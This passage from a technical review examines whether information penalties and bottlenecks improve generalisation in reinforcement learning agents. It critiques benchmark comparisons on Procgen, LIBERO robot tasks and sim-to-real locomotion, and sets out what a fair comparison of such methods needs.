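Compression can also do harm without any shortcut or change of distribution. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues point out in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that an agent trained on a few levels can't be sure how a new one works, even if the screen shows everything. The best policy may therefore need to look for information and remember it, although doing so brought no reward in training.

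The paper's example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. It can find them by looking through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map. After enough practice it reads the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

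An information penalty doesn't reliably stop a policy from relying on the wrong feature. If the otters are equally likely to be in any of eight enclosures, finding them takes about 3 bits in total, whether the policy uses the map or the windows. The map provides all 3 bits at once, while the windows provide them gradually, and using the map earns more reward in training.

In an experiment, Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess what an image showed, losing a point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. The agent learned to give the same answer every time, so on new images it often repeated a wrong one indefinitely. Suppose it thinks one label has an 80% chance of being right and another 20%, and the episode ends after 100 guesses. The average scores are as follows:

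| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | −20 |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | −0.8 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | −0.2 |

To follow the best strategy, the agent only has to remember that its first guess failed. But on the training images its first guess is always right, so remembering a failure never earns it any reward. A penalty on what the agent remembers can only make it less likely to learn to do so.

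Each test episode is like a draw from all the environments that fit the training data, and the agent doesn't know which one it got. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent's own lack of knowledge hides part of the state. The best policy for it generally needs memory, and it may take actions that aren't the best in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is one such action, since someone who knew the zoo would go straight to the otters.

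Compression conflicts with choosing the right action when that action depends on something the agent has to find out during the episode. There is no conflict when one policy works well in every plausible environment, as seems to be the case for Lu's CartPole agent. The conflict is strongest for penalties like RPC's, which discourage surprising observations, and milder for InfoBot's, which doesn't penalize observations of the maze. Training levels that are hard enough to cause mistakes also reduce the conflict, because the agent then earns reward by remembering a mistake.

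Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that bottlenecks may help because the noise in the code hides part of the state during training, so the agent has to learn to act under uncertainty. However, they prove that general-purpose randomness, such as an entropy bonus, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. An agent should act decisively in a familiar maze and explore in an unfamiliar one, but an entropy bonus doesn't depend on how familiar the maze is. A bottleneck's noise can vary between states, but it adapts to how useful detail is in training, which isn't the same as how uncertain the agent is about new levels.

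Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. A KL penalty pushes each policy towards a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested LEEP on four procedurally generated games with 200 training levels and five random seeds. It clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus on new levels in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's test score fell below the untrained policy's during training, while LEEP's didn't.

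LEEP lets the agent use any information on the screen without penalty, and penalises it only where its behaviour depends on the particular levels it trained on. The combined policy sees the same screen as the four individual policies but doesn't depend on which of them is acting. By the same argument as for default policies, the average penalty is at least as large as the information an action gives, once the state is known, about which sample of levels trained the policy.

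## How the penalty compares with other ways of improving generalisation

There are simpler ways to reduce overfitting than an information penalty, such as randomly altering the training images, choosing training levels more carefully, training the policy and the critic separately, or starting from a pretrained vision network. The few broad comparisons mostly favour these alternatives, but the comparisons have design flaws that leave the size of the difference uncertain.

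### IBAC-SNI on sixteen games

Igl's group tuned IBAC-SNI, their noisy encoder with a KL penalty, on CoinRun. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) reports results for it on all 16 procedurally generated games in Procgen, including CoinRun. Each agent trained on 200 easy levels of one game for 25 million steps, then played levels from the full range. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) added the last two methods below. The scores are percentages of PPO's score, averaged over all the games and ten seeds.

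| Method | What it adds to PPO | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| IBAC-SNI | Information penalty, weight decay and data augmentation | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Training on blends of images | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| PLR | More practice on levels with more left to learn | 106.7 | 128.3 |
| RAD | Randomly altered images | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | A penalty for reacting to such alterations | 118.9 | 139.7 |
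| PPG | Alternating phases of training for policy and critic | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC | Separate networks for policy and critic | 132.2 | 163.7 |

IBAC-SNI's average of 102.9 on new levels hides a wide spread. Its median was only 86.2, and it beat PPO in just six of the 16 games. The average depends heavily on Heist, a maze game in which IBAC-SNI scored 9.8 and PPO 2.4. Without that game, it would be about 83. (The paper's list of scores gives PPO 11.7 on another game, Dodgeball, but the published average comes out right only if that is a misprint for 1.7.)

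The wins themselves look suspicious. These are the scores for the six games that IBAC-SNI won and for two that it lost badly:

| Game | IBAC-SNI, training levels | IBAC-SNI, new levels | PPO, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 4.8 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Maze | 8.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Leaper | 2.7 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Ninja | 8.3 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.2 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| CoinRun | 9.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| BigFish | 19.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
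| StarPilot | 26.7 | 4.9 | 24.7 |

In five of its six wins, the agent did better on new levels than on its training levels. In Heist, the agent gets a reward of 10 for solving a level and nothing otherwise, so it apparently solved 98% of the new levels and 48% of the training levels. An evaluation error seems more likely than a real effect. A regulariser can shrink the generalisation gap, but it's hard to see how one could reverse it this much when both sets of levels come from the same generator. The sixth win, on CoinRun, is smaller than the variation between seeds.

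A faulty evaluation would also cast doubt on the losses, which are severe as reported. On BigFish, IBAC-SNI earned more than twice PPO's score in training but did about as well as random play on new levels.

The methods also received unequal tuning. Raileanu and colleagues ran Igl's code with the settings that had worked best on CoinRun, including β = 0.0001. Since the best β in Igl's own two games differed by a factor of 100, one value is unlikely to suit all 16 Procgen games. For their own method they tried six penalty strengths on Procgen, and for RAD they used whichever alteration did best on each game's test levels. Choosing the alteration game by game doesn't explain the whole advantage, since a version of their method that only cropped the image still scored 132.7.

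These numbers appear in more than one paper but come from a single re-test. Raileanu and Fergus print identical figures for IBAC-SNI. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also copies its Procgen scores from earlier papers, and concludes that a suitable augmentation helps in almost every game.

### Showing the agent what to ignore

DrAC, the method behind UCB-DrAC, also uses a KL penalty, but one that compares the policy's response to an image with its response to an altered copy. If f(s) is the altered image and V the critic's estimate, the training algorithm subtracts

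α [KL(π(a|s)‖π(a|f(s))) + (V(s) − V(f(s)))²]

from PPO's objective, with α = 0.1. Suppose a CoinRun policy jumps with probability 0.9 in one picture and 0.5 in a recoloured copy. The KL term is 0.37 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.037. If the policy jumps with probability 0.9 in both, the term is zero, however much the policy relies on the obstacle.

An ordinary information penalty treats a bit about the obstacle the same as a bit about the artwork. DrAC's penalty applies only to details that the alteration changes, so it adds knowledge that the training rewards don't contain, but someone has to supply harmless alterations. Flipping the picture, for example, isn't harmless, because it swaps left and right and the policy should respond differently. UCB-DrAC reduces the guesswork by choosing among eight alterations during training, favouring those that have recently led to high returns.

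RAD instead feeds the altered images directly into PPO's update. This disturbs the importance weights in the same way as noise in a bottleneck, because the policy's action probabilities for the altered image differ from those it used when acting. With some alterations, RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC did as well or better.

Raileanu and colleagues also tested whether the agents ignored backgrounds. They changed only the background of an image and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. They didn't report this for IBAC-SNI, so the test doesn't show whether the bottleneck removed background information.

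### A critic that needs to recognise the level

Raileanu and Fergus trace some overfitting to the critic. In their example, two levels of Ninja start with the same layout but different backgrounds, and the agent should run right in both. One level takes 24 steps to finish and the other 50, so at a discount factor of 0.999 the starting positions are worth 9.76 and 9.51. The critic can predict this difference only from features that identify the level, such as its background. If the policy shares the critic's network, it gets those features too.

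Their experiments with PPO support this. As they raised the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000, the critic's predictions got worse while the agent's scores on new levels improved.

Simply separating the policy and value networks leaves the policy learning too little, even on the training levels. Training the policy network to predict advantages as well fixes this, because advantages depend less than values on the length of the level. This alone raised the score on new levels to 162.3. IDAAC adds a penalty if another network can predict from the codes which of two observations came first in an episode. This raised the score to 163.7, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

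This suggests a weakness in IBAC, whose policy and critic use the same compressed code. The penalty favours removing level-specific detail from the code, while the critic's training favours keeping it. Applying the bottleneck only to the policy and giving the critic the full state would avoid this conflict. RPC has this design, but its experiments don't include Procgen.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

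Researchers still use Procgen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the usual protocol of 200 easy training levels. In Zisselman and colleagues' experiments on Maze and Heist, a network trained to copy ordinary demonstrators got slightly worse on new levels as training continued, while one trained to copy blindfolded demonstrators kept improving. Neither paper retests an information penalty.

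Procgen scores can easily mislead. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared PPO's scores with those of a random player in eight games. In Heist, random play solved about 32% of new levels, while PPO agents trained for 8 million steps solved 29%. A longer run with more parallel environments raised the score on training levels to 6.94 but left the score on new levels at 3.00. Raileanu's PPO score of 2.4 in the same game is probably no better than chance either, so dividing IBAC-SNI's score by it is not very informative.

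Scores also depend on whether the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities at test time or always takes the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 without it, while random play scored 1.17. Other games showed the opposite effect. The choice could matter a great deal for information penalties, since a penalised policy often stays more random than an ordinary one, but Keshari tested only PPO.

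Keshari also audited the released code of 12 projects. Six of them, including IBAC-SNI, report a running average of test scores taken during training. This average combines scores from several versions of the policy, so it isn't the score of any single trained agent. The six projects measure training and test scores the same way, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published figure is wrong.

### A robot policy with and without a bottleneck

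*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty with a hard limit inside the same robot policy. The policy, CoRP, is small by current standards, with 48.9 million parameters, and learns by copying demonstrations. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns each camera view into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. A resampler condenses these into 48 tokens using 48 learned queries, which gather information from the patches and are adjusted by the written instruction. A final network turns the condensed tokens, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into a short sequence of movements.

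Chen and colleagues trained the policy with and without the resampler, and with and without a VIB on each token. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks in four groups of ten, with 50 attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 89.6 | 99.6 | 55.8 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
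| All 256 tokens and VIB | 87.8 | 99.4 | 33.6 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| 48 tokens | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| 48 tokens and VIB | 87.8 | 99.2 | 33.0 | 83.6 | 75.9 |

The token budget helped and the VIB hurt, mostly on the Goal tasks. These ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. A version of the policy without language succeeded in 9.2% of attempts there, about what it would get by picking a task at random.

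Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to the KL term, which pulls every token towards the same standard normal distribution regardless of the instruction. To test this, they kept the picture the same, swapped in another task's instruction and measured how much the 48 tokens changed. The tokens changed by 49.7% without the VIB and by 13.6% with it.

This is plausible given how the penalty is calculated. Specifying one of ten instructions takes 2.3 nats. The penalty covers each token separately, so if all 48 tokens reflect the instruction, it can count those 2.3 nats 48 times, or about 110 nats per view. The final network gets the instruction directly anyway. A prior that also received the instruction would remove this part of the penalty, just as a default policy that sees the walls of a maze lets the agent use that information without penalty. Chen and colleagues tested only a fixed prior.

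Some results fit the explanation less well. With all 256 tokens and no VIB, swapping the instruction changed the tokens by only 5.4%, yet the policy succeeded at more Goal tasks than the 48-token version with the VIB. The best of the four versions also had the highest training loss. If the penalty had removed detail that the policy needed, the demonstrations should have been harder for the VIB versions to copy.

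The penalty was also weak, with β = 4 × 10⁻⁸. The 48 tokens for one view contain 36,864 numbers, so even if each carried a full nat, the penalty would add only about 0.0015 to the loss. Some of the harm may therefore come from the noise or the extra layer that produces it. A version with the same noisy layer and β = 0 would have separated these effects from the penalty's.

The benefit of the token budget has more than one possible explanation too. In principle, 36,864 numbers can store far more than any of these tasks requires. The resampler also changes how the policy selects visual information, so better selection may matter more than limited capacity.

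The study trained each version once and tried only one value of β for the VIB. The fall from 95.8% to 33.0% on the Goal tasks is too large to be chance variation across 500 attempts, but a second training run might give a different result. More importantly, the test scenes came from the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether compression helps in unfamiliar scenes. It is still good evidence that a standard VIB can damage a policy that follows instructions.

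Pretraining made as large a difference as the token budget. Average success fell from 97.0% to 78.1% with a randomly initialised vision network of the same design, and to 77.2% when the pretrained network was frozen. But a different network, ResNet-34, did worse with pretraining on labelled photographs (74.5%) than without it (82.1%). Chen and colleagues also tried CoRP on real two-armed robots, where it put a spoon in a bowl in nine of ten attempts, but they didn't test a VIB there.

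A VIB can still be useful in a robot policy that keeps its original pathway. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) attach one to the side of a policy trained on demonstrations and block its gradients from changing that policy. They then freeze everything and use reinforcement learning to adjust the VIB's code, which mostly has 8 to 32 dimensions and so gives the agent a small space to explore. On four real tasks, average success rose by 33.7 percentage points over the original policies. This gain comes after further learning, so it isn't a zero-shot result, and Yu and colleagues call the VIB "more of a regularizer than an invariance guarantee".

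### Hard limits on a representation

A KL penalty grows with the amount of information a policy uses, so training favours using more only when the added reward outweighs the added penalty. A hard limit caps the size of the code, in either values or bits, and imposes no penalty below that cap.

| Method | What it restricts | Greatest possible information per state |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on a noisy code | Average information, through a price | No fixed maximum |
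| Fewer tokens | The number of vectors passed on | Set only by numerical precision |
| Discrete code | The list of possible codes | log₂(number of codes) |
| Fixed projection | The number of dimensions | Set only by numerical precision |

Only a discrete code has a built-in limit in bits that doesn't depend on how precisely the computer stores numbers. A code with eight parts, each taking one of 64 values, can hold at most 8 × log₂ 64 = 48 bits. Within that limit, nothing pushes the policy to ignore a rare hazard, as a penalty might, but nothing pushes it to discard useless detail either. The nine bits that identify one of 500 training levels would easily fit.

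Zang, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning In Deep RL Via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, therefore combine the limit with a separate training objective. Their method, RepDIB, adds a variational and discrete bottleneck to an existing self-supervised method, which learns a representation from the agent's observations without labels. The existing method determines what the code should keep, and the bottleneck leaves less room for everything else. Zang and colleagues focus mainly on observations with irrelevant content, and report strong improvements on several benchmarks, with both live and recorded data, and on a task with a real robot arm. These results support using discrete codes to help learn representations, though the gains come from the combination of the two methods.

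Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, use a simpler hard limit. An encoder produces D numbers, z, and a fixed matrix B reduces them to k numbers:

h = Bᵀz, with BᵀB = I

The policy and critic take only h as input. The algorithm draws B at random before training and never changes it. Because BᵀB = I, the columns of B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

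The condition BᵀB = I keeps learning stable. Let W be the encoder's last layer, so that the network as a whole uses A = BᵀW. A gradient step of size η on the loss L changes W by −ηB(∂L/∂A). This changes A by −ηBᵀB(∂L/∂A) = −η(∂L/∂A), so the network learns exactly as it would if the encoder produced k numbers directly. Without the condition, BᵀB would stretch the update more in some directions than in others. In a test on a simulated humanoid with k = 8, using an ordinary random matrix for B made the encoder's outputs grow out of control and lowered performance.

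Todorov and Sabatelli prove that the projection keeps everything needed to represent the best value function if that function is linear in z and k is at least its rank. In their experiments, two dimensions were enough for simple control problems. On Atari games, simulated robots and a set of ten robot-arm tasks, agents typically matched unrestricted agents once k passed a small threshold that depended on the task. Todorov and Sabatelli used ten seeds per setting and tuned the hyperparameters for the unrestricted agent, which makes this a fair test of whether compression reduces performance.

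The experiment with a two-dimensional projection doesn't test generalisation, because it aimed to match ordinary agents on the tasks they trained on. Two dimensions may also hold a lot of information, since two numbers at 32-bit precision can store up to 64 bits and the projection adds no noise. A small number of dimensions therefore doesn't show that an agent has discarded information about its training levels.

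### From simulation to a real robot

A robot trained in simulation can learn from facts that its real counterpart can't observe, such as the friction of the ground or the height of the terrain. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, use a bottleneck to work out these facts from the robot's recent experience. In their method, the Historical Information Bottleneck (HIB), an encoder turns the latest observations and actions, H, into a code Z. Training minimises

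−I(Z;P) + β I(H;Z)

where P stands for the hidden facts. The first term rewards codes that reveal P, and the second is the usual VIB penalty. Since I(Z;P) is hard to calculate, the program instead makes a transformed version of Z point in the same direction as a transformed encoding of P. The policy receives Z and the robot's current observation.

In one set of simulations, a four-legged robot had to walk with varying physical properties, such as friction. He and colleagues trained the robot on one range of values and tested it on that range and two wider ones.

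| Method | How it uses the hidden facts | Training range | Wider range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Sees them at all times | 973 | 946 | 922 |
| HIB | Learns to infer them | 947 | 928 | 905 |
| DreamWaQ | Gives them to the critic | 877 | 820 | 802 |
| Student | Imitates the teacher | 864 | 829 | 793 |
| Dropper | Gradually loses them | 334 | 288 | 286 |
| Domain randomisation | Never sees them | 224 | 203 | 165 |

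HIB scored close to the teacher and lost 4% of its score in the widest range, while the student and DreamWaQ lost 8% to 9%. These results are only partly out of distribution, because the wider ranges include values the robot had already encountered. HIB also did well when the robot's leg lengths changed, although the student scored slightly higher in one of the hardest settings.

On simulated terrain, the margins were smaller. HIB succeeded on 96.7% of stairs, compared with 94.2% for the best alternative, and on 85.8% of obstacle courses, compared with 82.1% for the best alternative there. On slopes the difference was only 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

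He and colleagues then ran the policy on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, without further training. It got down stairs listed as 0.6 metres high in all ten attempts, while DreamWaQ failed completely. They also report no failures on the other terrain they tried. Ten attempts are few, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. The experiment is also a rare zero-shot test outside a simulator.

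It's much less clear that compression caused the improvement. In the version labelled as having no bottleneck, the researchers removed both the KL term and the training signal that came from the hidden facts. That version almost failed, but it would probably have performed poorly without the training signal even with the KL term.

The theory in the paper also supports the first term only. It shows that the error in estimated values is at most a term for what the history can't reveal plus

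2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how badly the model predicts the hidden facts and r_max is the highest reward per step. Compression doesn't appear in the formula. The bound is also very loose. At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 198, although no return can exceed 100.

### What a fair comparison needs

The comparisons share several faults, the first of which is that they use too few seeds. The average Procgen scores of PPO and IBAC-SNI have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points across seeds. The difference between two methods therefore has a standard error of 3.8 points with ten seeds each and 6.9 with three. IBAC-SNI's lead of 2.9 points over PPO could easily be due to chance, and a study with three seeds could miss a real difference of ten points. This variation cannot be estimated from Chen's study, which used only one seed.

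Unequal tuning can favour either the penalty or the methods it is compared with. Researchers who introduce a penalty usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. Raileanu's re-test took the penalty's settings from another study but searched for the new method's settings. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for each method and score them on a separate set of validation levels.

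The most serious fault in these comparisons is testing several changes at once. On Procgen, IBAC-SNI was combined with weight decay and data augmentation, while the PPO baseline had neither. Any gain might have come from those additions, and so might any loss, because poorly chosen augmentation can ruin an agent. Igl's CoinRun experiment avoided this problem by giving every agent both weight decay and augmentation. A penalty may add little to an agent that already has well-chosen augmentation, and no experiment on the full Procgen benchmark has measured how much it adds.

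Chen's two-by-two layout would suit this question. One group of agents would use augmentation, the other would not, and half of each group would have the information penalty. A further group of agents with the noisy encoder and β = 0, like the control in InfoBot's maze experiment, would show whether the penalty has any effect beyond that of the noise.
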